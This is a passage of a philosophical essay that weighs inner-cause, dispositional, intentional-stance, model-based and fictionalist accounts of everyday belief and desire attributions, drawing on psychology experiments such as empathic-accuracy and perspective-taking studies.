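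Curry doubts the first premise because different questions about the same action call for different reasons. His example is Patrick, a graduate student who walks to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink. If we ask why he went to the fridge, the answer is that he believes the Soylent is there. If we ask why he fetched Soylent, the answer may be that he thinks it is nutritious.

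His main objection is to the second premise, and he takes it from Ryle. We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, or that it broke because it was brittle. When we call the glass brittle, we describe what sort of glass it was and what it would do if something struck it, not a further event that happened to it. In the same way, Patrick's belief that Soylent is filling consists in his dispositions to say so, to think of Soylent when he is hungry, to fetch it and so on. His walk to the fridge is one of the things that someone with those dispositions does.

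Davidson would ask why that belief explains the walk, when Patrick also believes that Soylent is delicious and this belief too disposes him to fetch it. Curry replies that "walked to the fridge" is an incomplete description of what Patrick did. He walked there hungrily, not gluttonously, and these are different actions even if they would look identical on film. Only one of the beliefs fits a full enough description of the action.

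This only shifts the difficulty, because something still has to make the walk a hungry one. The obvious candidate is what Patrick would have done if his beliefs had been different. He would have stayed on the sofa if he had not thought the drink filling, but he would have gone even if he had disliked the taste. The walk then depends on his belief that the drink is filling and not on his belief about its taste, and we can say so without any view about how he works inside. In most everyday cases this is all the neighbour needs, so Curry is right that Davidson's second premise is false as it stands.

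The remaining cases involve a backup reason. Mary went for a walk because she wanted bread, but if she had not wanted bread, she would have remembered a letter she had to post and made the same walk. Her walk does not depend on her wish for bread, even though that wish is why she went. Curry could describe the walk more finely, as one made with a shopping bag and no letter, so that it does depend on the wish. But if the forgotten letter is already in the bag, the walk looks the same whichever reason she has. The only difference is in how the walk came about, since she was thinking of bread when she put on her coat. Production therefore gives the right answer here, while simple dependence does not.

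The belief itself need not be part of the mechanism that produces the action in this case. A passing thought about the bread bin could have produced it, as Davidson supposed. Curry also allows that Davidson's conclusion may be true even though the argument for it fails, because having a belief includes being disposed to have certain thoughts and urges, and these may produce actions. His own thesis is about what ordinary people mean when they attribute beliefs, not about what is going on inside Mary, which is a matter for experiment.

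Experimenters can test dependence on beliefs fairly directly by varying what people believe separately from the facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research on smokers in which believing that they were getting nicotine affected their cravings more than actually getting it. Cravings evidently depend on beliefs, but this finding fits equally well with Ryle's account of belief and with Fodor's.

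### Fodor's argument from success

Jerry Fodor gave a more sweeping argument in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A stranger telephones him from Arizona and invites him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. Several days later and thousands of miles away, the stranger meets him as he gets off the plane. The stranger had worked out what Fodor intended from only a few sounds on the telephone, and had correctly predicted where Fodor's body would be the next week. Fodor remarked that weather forecasts are less reliable than this.

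Fodor concluded that folk psychology's success in prediction makes it probably true, so the beliefs and desires it mentions probably exist. He added that it is more than a list of separate tips, because its generalisations combine to cover people and situations that the attributor has never met. These generalisations have exceptions, but so do those of geology. Geologists say that a winding river erodes its outer bank, and they do not withdraw the claim because a dam can stop the erosion.

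The argument needs a further premise to show that beliefs and desires are inner causes. Fodor held that behaviour comes at the end of a chain of unobservable mental events, and that everyone who attributes beliefs takes this for granted. Curry notes that Fodor stipulated this because it seemed plausible to him, and that he dismissed squabbling about intuitions as "vulgar". Without that stipulation, the stranger's success at the airport is evidence that people have beliefs and intentions, but it is little evidence about what kind of state these are.

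Rosenberg also admits that folk psychology works well in face-to-face dealings, so he and Fodor disagree mainly about why it works, though neither measured how well it does.

### How well people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues devised what became the standard test of empathic accuracy, the ability to tell what another person is thinking or feeling from moment to moment. Two people wait in a room while a hidden camera films them. Afterwards each watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again and guesses what the other was thinking or feeling at the points where the other stopped it. Raters compare the guesses with the notes and score the match from 0 to 100. Strangers typically score around 20, and close friends and spouses around 30 to 35.

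These scores are better than they sound, because the guesser has no list to choose from. People could be thinking of almost anything, so random guesses would score close to zero. The scoring also treats each person's notes as an accurate record of what they were thinking. Nisbett and Wilson's work may be a reason to doubt that, though reporting a passing thought is easier than reporting what caused a choice.

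Most people believe they could judge another person's thoughts and feelings more accurately by imagining themselves in that person's position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this belief in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described some of the tests to 336 people, and about two thirds expected this strategy to improve accuracy.

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short films. Some read instructions to adopt the person's perspective, and others received no advice. Those who followed the instructions took longer and did slightly worse on average, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The results for participants without instructions bear more directly on Fodor's premise, and they varied greatly from task to task. In one experiment, participants correctly identified the emotion on about 19 of 24 faces, choosing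 from four emotions each time. In another, they watched ten people answer questions and judged who was lying. They were correct for about 4.9 of the ten, no better than chance.

The next nine experiments mostly paired people with a romantic partner or with a stranger they had just met. In one of them, members of couples rated how much their partner liked 37 activities, such as bowling and washing the dishes, on a seven-point scale. Without special instructions, they gave their partner's exact answer for about 12 activities and missed by 1.2 points on average. In another experiment, partners' guesses about each other's opinions correlated 0.33 on average with the real answers, while strangers' guesses correlated only 0.07. Taking the other's perspective again brought no reliable improvement.

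The last experiment added a third strategy, asking the other person. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", again on a seven-point scale.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in points | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
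| Used whatever strategy seemed best | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined and wrote about a day in the partner's life | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Spent five minutes asking about the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Someone choosing numbers at random would get about three exactly right. Two other groups asked about only half of the statements and became more accurate only about that half. The people who had asked were far more accurate than the others but hardly more confident.

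These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people who live together know each other's minds in detail, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they have real opinions to know. If partners have real opinions and predictors simply lack information about them, guesses should be poor but improve when the predictor asks, which is what Eyal and colleagues found. But they scored the guesses against another set of answers, not against what the partners later did. The improvement shows that what people say agrees reasonably well with what they tick on a form, and Rosenberg could accept that.

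Fodor's telephone call resembles the condition in which people asked. The stranger did not have to guess whether Fodor would enjoy a trip to Arizona, because Fodor said he was coming. He also had to predict an arrival rather than a point on a scale. He could have been wrong about why Fodor accepted (the fee, the sunshine, vanity) and still met the right plane. Low scores in the laboratory therefore do little to discredit ordinary successes such as keeping appointments. In a book that Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* introduces, Nicholas Epley, one of the three experimenters, writes that cooperative society is "barely imaginable" without the ability to infer what others think and want.

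This defence creates a problem for Fodor, however. If the stranger could meet the plane while knowing so little about his guest's mind, he may not have needed a theory of minds. He could have gone to the airport at the same time by relying on the behaviour rule that people who promise to be on a plane are usually on it. Fodor needs successful predictions that people could not make with such a rule. For example, if Fodor had misheard the date and thought the lecture was on Wednesday, a host who learned of the mistake would use Fodor's false belief to predict that he would come on Wednesday.

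Eyal and colleagues gave adults one test of this kind. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges all four containers in the room. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Across four experiments, the average estimate for the red container ranged from 21% to 39% among participants given no special instructions, although Vicki could not have known the violin was there. Instructions to take her perspective lowered the estimate somewhat. Adults do not make the young child's error outright, but their own knowledge still seems to affect what they expect of someone who lacks it. The record of predicting behaviour is therefore weakest in the cases that matter most to Fodor's argument, so the argument gives the inner-cause view only modest support.

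### Beliefs in the laboratory

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that beliefs are inner causes because psychologists have discovered facts about beliefs that only structured inner states can explain. This argument does not rely on the success of everyday attribution. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, an item with content that the mind stores, retrieves and combines with others much as a computer handles data. They oppose Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a modern version of Ryle's view that a belief is a set of dispositions.

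Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of sorting playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. They explain the difference by the form of the rule each person has in mind. Someone with the negative rule has to recognise a spade as a spade and then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. Schwitzgebel can say that the two groups have different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but this restates the result without explaining it.

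A 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues supports the same idea. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 appeared too briefly for them to notice. They then responded faster to an 8, but an 8 shown just as briefly did not make them respond faster to a 3. An association between the two numbers would probably have worked in both directions. The one-way effect suggests that people had stored something with the logical form of the sentence and drew the inference without awareness.

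Structure of this kind would also explain how people can hold contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that people keep beliefs in separate stores and do not always consult them together. They also expect people to confirm a stored claim faster than one that has to be worked out. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets should, other things being equal, agree with that faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127.

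Some defenders of this view rely heavily on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Some were paid $1 for this lie and others $20. Afterwards, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but those paid $1 had to reconcile the lie with their belief that they were decent people, and did so by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

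If this explanation is correct, beliefs change one another because of what they are about. But the evidence for it has weakened. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported results from 39 laboratories that repeated a later version of the experiment, in which students write an essay against their own opinions. Students who had freely agreed to write it changed their opinions no more than students whom the experimenters had told to write it, although the theory implies that free choice should matter. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite studies in which people rank some items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and later rank the chosen one higher, even when amnesia prevents them from remembering the choice. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this procedure can produce such a shift even when nobody's preferences have changed, because the choice reveals which item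 the person already liked slightly more.

The sorting and inference experiments do not share these problems, but they support a narrower conclusion. Both sorting rules pick out the same cards, so they differ in form. Rosenberg could accept that brains contain states whose form affects how fast people sort, and still deny that these states are about cards. The findings also may not extend to standing beliefs, such as Mary's belief that the shop opens at eight, which might be stored quite differently from a rule that someone keeps in mind for a few minutes.

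Schwitzgebel can also reply that representations help to produce behaviour, but that the belief is the set of dispositions they give rise to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we should identify beliefs with whatever explains the behaviour. The dispute is partly about which of two real things, the representations or the dispositions, to call "belief". Both sides can accept that structured inner states are involved when Mary plans her morning.

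Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that a serious theory of stored representations "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". Schwitzgebel describes a mother who insists that her son does not smoke marijuana, yet feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and tells her therapist that she is worried. Most people would hesitate to say what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes both that he smokes it and that he doesn't, and that the two beliefs are held in different stores and affect different behaviour. If such cases are common, beliefs may be real inner causes even though people often attribute the wrong ones. That would be a problem for Fodor's argument, which infers that beliefs exist from how often people attribute them correctly.

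### Which actions belief and desire explain

Carruthers accepts that belief and desire explain some actions, but he excludes habits, fast skilled actions and much emotional behaviour. *Which actions?*, his summary of the early chapters of *Explaining Our Actions*, gives examples of what he excludes. A professional tennis player begins to return a serve before he is conscious of where the ball is going. When someone picks up a cup, a visual system that has no part in her decisions guides how she adjusts her fingers. People pull faces in fear or disgust, and run from a sudden threat without first considering where running will get them.

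People rarely notice how many such actions there are, because they so easily supply reasons for them. Carruthers imagines the tennis player saying afterwards that he saw heavy topspin coming to his forehand and decided to hit the ball down the line. If "saw" and "decided" refer to conscious seeing and deliberate choice, this is almost certainly false, and the player has made the same kind of mistake as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, despite being an expert at what he is describing.

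A defender of the usual model might answer that the player would not be on court if he did not want to win. Davidson allowed for this, writing that during a continuing activity such as driving, more or less fixed purposes, desires and habits direct the whole enterprise. The player's wish to win explains why he is playing, and perhaps why he trained himself to hit that shot. That does not show that he chose this particular return in the light of his beliefs. The same distinction applies to Mary's walk. She may have decided to go to the shop because she wanted bread, then locked the door out of habit and jumped back from a bicycle before she had time to think.

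Carruthers thinks that the ordinary model gets much right about decisions like Mary's. In *The Will*, he argues that cognitive scientists cannot do without intentions, which they often study under the name of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. His example is a student who means to revise for a test but is tempted by a video game. Once the intention becomes active, it directs her attention to her textbook and suppresses competing plans. Young people become better at this as the front of the brain matures, so there is some truth in the everyday idea that willpower comes in degrees. But much of what people call willpower is a cleverer tactic, such as putting the temptation out of sight.

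Carruthers's biggest correction to the model concerns desire. Philosophers usually treat a desire as an attitude to a proposition, so if Mary wants bread, she wants it to be true that she has bread. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with some degree of pleasure built into it. Mary imagines coming home with a warm loaf, systems in her brain that assess value respond with pleasure, and the pleasure becomes part of how she represents the trip. She does the same for staying at home, and the comparison influences her decision. On this account, her desire can be mistaken, as a belief can, if it represents the trip as better for her than it is.

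Some of what people call belief would also have to be reclassified. In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers describes a juror who weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty. Many philosophers would call this a typical case of forming a belief. Carruthers, building on work by Keith Frankish, thinks that a juror like this has often formed an intention to think and act from then on as if the defendant were guilty. He also treats memory for facts and memory for episodes in one's life as two kinds of belief that rely on partly separate brain networks.

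Such corrections to folk psychology do not by themselves show that Churchland is right about it, because replacing a mistaken account of desire is different from finding that nobody has desires. If Carruthers is correct, Fodor was wrong to treat desires as attitudes to propositions, but Mary still has an inner state that represents getting bread, makes the trip attractive and helps to produce her decision. The neighbour said only that Mary wanted bread, which does not depend on Fodor's account of desire.

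This evidence makes it unreasonable to expect one verdict on all attributions. Rosenberg's claim that every explanation citing a belief and a desire is false doesn't fit psychologists' findings about deliberate decisions, and their findings about habit, skill and emotion don't fit Fodor's confidence that such explanations are mostly true. We have to judge whether the neighbour is right action by action, and sometimes she could find out herself. If she left two fresh loaves on Mary's doorstep at half past seven, and Mary took them in but still set off for the shop at eight as usual, with nothing else to buy, the neighbour would have good reason to stop saying that Mary goes there because she wants bread.

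## The view that attributions describe patterns, not mechanisms

According to the pattern view, "Mary wants bread" describes what Mary does and what she would do if things were different, and it can be true whatever goes on in her brain. Philosophers who hold this view think the right way to learn about what Mary wants is to test her behaviour, as the neighbour does by leaving bread on Mary's doorstep to see whether she still goes to the shop.

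### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what its design is meant to make it do. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how someone has set it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.)

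The intentional stance is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent. To predict Mary this way, the neighbour would go through four steps:

1. She decides to treat Mary as a rational agent.
2. She works out what Mary ought to believe, given where Mary has been and what matters to her.
3. She works out what Mary ought to want, starting from things nearly everyone wants, such as food and comfort, and adding whatever Mary believes would help her get them.
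4. She asks what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that Mary will do it.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to attribute all the truths relevant to the target's interests that experience has made available to her. We apply this rule strictly. If a man watched someone load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, hardly anyone will believe him. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, Mary may wrongly think the shop is open because she believes, correctly, that a friend told her so and that the friend is usually reliable. The neighbour also starts by assuming that Mary is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate when necessary.

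The strategy rarely yields exact predictions. In chess it usually narrows the many legal moves to about half a dozen plausible ones. We can't use it to predict the exact words a politician will use in a speech, but we may be able to predict with confidence which side she will take.

The strategy also works on things that few people would call believers. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second best. We could even say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, believes it is there now, and therefore stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, the strategy lets us make predictions that we usually have no other practical way of making.

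Dennett then makes a much bolder claim, that being a believer is nothing more than being a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions. The strategy's success with Mary is a fact about her, even though her neighbour chooses whether to use it. On this view, thermostats are believers of a very modest kind and differ from us only in degree, though the difference is huge. We could connect a thermostat's controls to a water tank and they would regulate the water level just as well. The more ways a system has of learning about its surroundings and acting on them, the fewer other settings it could work in, and the more definite its beliefs are.

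### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians could use physics to predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict our behaviour without attributing beliefs or desires to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing any to it. It would then seem that we are believers only from the point of view of creatures who can't predict us from physics alone.

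Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something that exists whether or not anyone needs it. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they don't know which features of the event made a difference.

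The Martians could reply that they can calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They could run through a million variations and find that the market responds in the same way to some and not to others. They would have all the information, but to say what the first group had in common they would need a category such as "orders for 500 shares". Once they classified events that way, they would have found the pattern. Dennett adds that the Martians must already have the necessary concepts, because they make predictions and exchange information, and so have to treat one another as believers.

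A second story shows how useful the classification is. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks the caller to pick up some wine for dinner with the boss. A human who overhears this predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who makes the same prediction has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house, so the human's success without those calculations would look like magic to him.

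### When a pattern is real

The Martian story relies on the idea of a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains this idea with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program fills each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that the picture shows five black bars. It also changes some dots at random, so the bars appear through static.

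One can send such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the picture is random, no general method can do better. If it contains bars, one can send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. In Dennett's account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

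The pattern need not be perfect, and a little arithmetic shows how many errors it can survive. It takes about ten bits to say where one wrong dot is, so a list of exceptions soon becomes too long to be worth sending. But a more efficient code can save space even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. (If *p* is the share of wrong dots, the best code needs on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits per dot.)

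| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed to list the wrong dots | Bits needed with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

Both columns leave out the few bits needed to describe the bars. When half the dots are wrong, no code saves any bits and the bars are gone, even though the same program printed them.

In Mary's case, the data are everything she does, and the neighbour's shorter description is that she wants bread, believes the shop sells it, dislikes rain, and so on. The description will be wrong on some mornings, but it still picks out a real pattern if it predicts her behaviour enough better than chance to be useful.

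Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, yet one could build a chess-playing computer in it on a grid of about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew the rules could calculate the computer's next move by working through trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or could predict it by asking which move would be best for White. The second method is risky, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

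This account implies that two different patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her well overall, but they disagree about some important decisions, including whether she will take her own life. If Brown turns out to be right about that, Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. If neither can improve his interpretation by learning from such cases, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them describes Ella's real beliefs.

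This is hard to accept, and it doesn't follow from the pictures of bars. It is true only if no state in Ella's brain would settle the matter, and defenders of inner causes dispute that. Dennett himself considers it beyond doubt that there is a pattern in people's behaviour, but he treats the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it as a separate one. In 1981 he thought some version of Fodor's hypothesis about inner sentences would probably turn out to be true. He objected to treating it as obvious, and to assuming that people would have no beliefs if it were false.

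Dennett does not think that patterns are causally idle, either. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing the sign's message changes the size of the crowd, while changing its typeface hardly does. The size of the crowd therefore depends on what people come to believe. Dennett counts beliefs as causes in the sense that behaviour depends on them, but leaves open which causes produce the behaviour.

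Someone who accepts the shortcut view could agree with nearly all of this. Ptolemy's epicycles let astronomers describe thousands of planetary positions with a few numbers, so by Dennett's test there was a real pattern in how the planets appeared to move, even though the epicycles were not real. Mary has beliefs if "belief" names the regularity in her behaviour, but if it names a hidden thing that is supposed to produce that regularity, as epicycles were supposed to carry the planets, we can't use Dennett's test to find out whether she has any. We therefore need to know what people mean when they attribute beliefs.

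### Beliefs as dispositions

Ryle held that to attribute a belief is to attribute a set of dispositions. Curry gives the example of his niece, who believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. On Ryle's view, this means that she tends to confess to her mother when she has done something wrong, tell her about everything important, feel safe with her and expect forgiveness. The confession might be puzzling by itself, but it makes sense as part of this pattern.

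Eric Schwitzgebel developed the idea in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and reason that we associate with having it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when he wants a beer and to say "yes" if a friend asks whether there is any. He would feel surprised to find the fridge empty, and would conclude that he needn't stop at the shop. A person has the belief if he fits the stereotype closely enough and any departures from it are excusable. For example, he may keep quiet about the beer because he wants it for himself.

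Fitting a stereotype is a matter of degree, so Schwitzgebel can say that a mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana but worries about his red eyes is somewhere between believing and not believing that he does. On his view, a description of what she says, feels and does in each situation leaves nothing out. Dennett would reach a similar verdict, but he ties belief to successful prediction and rationality, while Schwitzgebel lets a person's silent thoughts and feelings count in their own right. The difference matters when two motives would lead to the same behaviour. If Mary wants bread and also has a letter to post, Schwitzgebel's pattern includes what she was thinking as she put on her coat.

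### What ordinary attributors seem to mean

Curry argues that experiments on everyday explanation fit Ryle's account at least as well as the idea that people think of beliefs as inner causes that produce behaviour. He relies on research by three psychologists.

Bertram Malle found that people explain accidental behaviour by its causes, much as they would explain a physical event, and intentional behaviour by the person's reasons. They might say that a boy cried out because he felt a pain, but if they think he did it on purpose, they give his reason, such as his belief that his mother would come. The more intentional an action seems to people, the more likely they are to explain it by reasons, and they also judge an action more intentional if someone has explained it that way. They often want to know whether the action was justified or whether to blame the person, and a description of what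 produced the movement would not help them decide.

Henry Wellman's group found the same division in young children. About 70% of children's "why" questions ask for explanations of actions. When preschoolers explain physically caused movements, they nearly always mention the physical cause, but almost all their explanations of intended actions mention something psychological. Talking with parents about how actions depend on beliefs also helps children pass false-belief tasks sooner, but talking about physical causes does not.

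Tania Lombrozo's work is the most relevant because she tested the difference between dependence and production. When people explained accidental behaviour by how it came about, both relations affected their judgements of what caused an outcome. When they explained intentional behaviour by its purpose, almost only dependence did. If an outcome depended on two people who had both acted intentionally, participants rated them similarly as causes, even though a continuous process connected only one of them to the outcome. The other was like Billy, who shot down the enemy fighter far from where Suzy's bomb fell.

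Curry concludes that we can explain this evidence without supposing that people think of beliefs as inner causes, and that we should not credit them with an idea they show no sign of using. He allows that many people would agree that beliefs are inner causes if asked. His claim is about what they do when they attribute beliefs, which may not match their theories of what they are doing.

Lombrozo's experiment gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. Her participants judged how people's actions were related to outcomes in the world, not how a person's belief was related to that person's own action, and someone might care about production in one case but not the other. Malle himself thinks people regard reasons as bringing about the decision to act, though Curry points out that he cites Davidson for this rather than data. A more direct experiment would be to tell people about Mary's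 wish for bread and the forgotten letter that would have sent her to the shop anyway, then ask why she went. If most of them said "for bread", they would have more than simple dependence in mind. Until someone does this, Curry has shown only that the inner-cause reading of ordinary talk is unproven, not that it is wrong.

### One model, many readings

Perhaps ordinary talk has no settled meaning on this point. In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith (2005) proposes that people use folk psychology the way some scientists use models. A biologist may describe an imaginary population in which a single gene affects survival, work out how it would evolve, and compare it with a real population. Any claim that the real population is like the imaginary one is added by the model's users, who can add different claims. One may use the model only to make predictions, while another takes it to show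 how evolution works in that species. Godfrey-Smith calls these different construals of the same model.

On this proposal, the neighbour builds a simplified imaginary Mary, with a few beliefs and wants, and uses it to think about the real one. The neighbour can do this well without deciding how closely the imaginary Mary's inner workings match the real Mary's. According to Godfrey-Smith, folk psychology itself is committed to "nothing", and Fodor and Dennett have each mistaken one possible construal for the meaning of the whole practice.

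He thinks people shift between construals as their purposes change. A driver who wonders whether the man in front wants to turn left needs only a prediction, but a jury that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired wants to know what was going on inside him. The shift can also happen during a conversation. In 2003 an American marine asked to leave the service because he didn't want to kill people. Someone who asks "What was he thinking when he joined?" may at first want only some sensible motive, and later want to know what he actually thought.

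One consequence is that many everyday attributions are neither definitely true nor definitely false. Godfrey-Smith admits that the same variety could arise if attributions had one fixed meaning, which people used strictly in court and loosely on the road, and he regards neither account as the default. His proposal explains why philosophers have found it so hard to agree on what ordinary people mean. But the question about Mary remains, because once the neighbour has chosen a construal, the facts determine whether the neighbour is right. She nearly always is on the driver's construal, though on the jury's an experiment could refute her claim.

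### Treating the mind as a fiction

Adam Toon, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, thinks that talk about the mind is metaphorical. An introduction to his book *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) gives the example of John, who is looking for the watering can because he thinks the plant needs water. On the usual view, John's thought is an inner state that represents the plant. Toon thinks there are no such states, and that we pick out a complex pattern in John's behaviour by speaking as if he had one.

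In *Defending mental fictionalism*, Toon (2025) says that we borrow this imaginary inner world from the outer world of speech and writing. People write "bread" on real shopping lists, and we talk as though Mary carried such a list in her head. On this view, the inner world is a useful fiction, hence the name mental fictionalism. Toon agrees with Rosenberg that there are no inner beliefs but, unlike Rosenberg, thinks the neighbour makes no mistake, just as nobody makes a mistake by saying that an argument has holes in it.

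Fictionalism has an obvious difficulty with the word "because". A character in a novel can't make a real person walk to a shop, so it is unclear how a fictional belief could explain Mary's walk. Kocsis and Pete (2022), in *The Sellarsian Fate of Mental Fictionalism*, argue that fictionalists who insist that attributions explain behaviour move towards either realism or eliminativism, and that avoiding both means playing down explanation. Toon could reply that the pattern behind the metaphor explains the behaviour. But then his account of why Mary went out is much the same as Ryle's, with an added claim about the imagery people use to express it.

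That added claim is also disputed. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* challenges Toon's statement that the metaphor of mind is a story we cannot avoid telling. People have talked about the states we now call mental for much longer, and in many more places, than they have had a concept of the mind as a private inner space. If so, they can attribute beliefs without the picture that Toon considers essential, which favours the dispositional account over his. *From monkeys to infants* raises a different objection, based on research with animals and young children. Fictionalists credit our success in predicting one another to a shared fiction, but monkeys and babies have not learned to take part in it.

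A milder position treats only some mental states in this way. *Mental fact and mental fiction (2022)* holds that standing beliefs and desires, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them, are less real than episodes of consciousness. It describes attributing these standing states as an attempt at modelling. On this view, Mary's thought about the empty bread bin would be a real event, while her standing belief that the shop opens at eight would be part of a model of her.

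All these positions rely on a comparison with science, where useful models contain things that do not exist, such as frictionless planes. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff treats mental representation and neural computation as idealisations of this kind. A critic responding to *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's The Idealized Mind* objects that a frictionless plane is a simplified version of something real, whereas the core concepts of cognitive science mix categories that don't belong together and so aren't simplified versions of anything.

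The dispute is about scientists' models, and everyday attribution may fare better. Physicists can say what a frictionless plane leaves out, and can make a real surface behave more like the ideal by polishing it. Similarly, we know some of what the perfectly rational agent of the intentional stance leaves out, such as forgetting and tiredness, and a rested person with a list should come closer to the ideal than an exhausted person without one. So we can reasonably call the rational agent an idealisation of real people. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an inner sentence about bread if nothing in Mary's brain even roughly resembles one.

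Other critics doubt that idealised claims can escape being true or false. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson describes Kirchhoff as one of very few philosophers since about the 1950s to say that some scientific theories are neither. Kirchhoff replies, in *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, that he meant only the idealised parts of models, and that models have other parts too. Godfrey-Smith could use the same defence. The neighbour's imaginary Mary may be neither true nor false, but the neighbour's claim that the real Mary will turn back if the shelves are empty can be false.

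### Living up to what people say

People can hear what others say about their beliefs and desires. Adam Morton, Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have argued that attributions change people as well as describing them, and that this is part of the reason the attributions so often come true.

Morton, in *The Importance of Being Understood* (2003), pointed out that people have to coordinate, so they have reason to act in ways that others can make sense of. McGeer calls this the regulative side of folk psychology. Chess players can anticipate each other partly because they have learned the same rules and the same ideas about what makes a good move. Children similarly learn what someone who wants or has promised something is supposed to do next. Their parents correct them when they don't do it, and in time they correct themselves.

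Zawidzki calls this mindshaping, which is also the title of his 2013 book. He argues that it had to come before accurate attribution. Almost any action fits countless combinations of beliefs and desires, so an observer starting from scratch would rarely find the right one in time. Imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make people similar enough for the observer's first guess to be good.

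Dennett had noticed the same effect on a small scale. A diner who orders an omelette and a lightly chilled white Burgundy may have been willing to eat many other things, but once he has ordered, he has an interest in getting exactly what he said he wanted. A similar process could make the neighbour right about Mary. Suppose Mary has no settled habit, and one morning the neighbour says, "You're someone who always gets her bread fresh." Mary likes the description. The next day she feels a little foolish reaching for a sliced loaf, so she goes to the baker, and within a month she is going every morning. The neighbour's prediction succeeds, although Mary did not have the preference when the neighbour first attributed it to her.

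Some experimental evidence supports McGeer and Zawidzki's view. In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen reported a study of littering among ten- and eleven-year-old schoolchildren. Adults repeatedly told one class that its pupils were tidy, and told another that they ought to be tidy. The children who were told they were tidy dropped less litter afterwards, and their improvement lasted longer. Each group was only one class, so other differences between the classes might account for some of the result.

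The regulative account therefore weakens Fodor's argument from success. On this account, people who say they will be on a plane usually are because, having said so, they make sure of it. Their reliability doesn't show that the stranger from Arizona had detected an existing state that would have caused the journey anyway.

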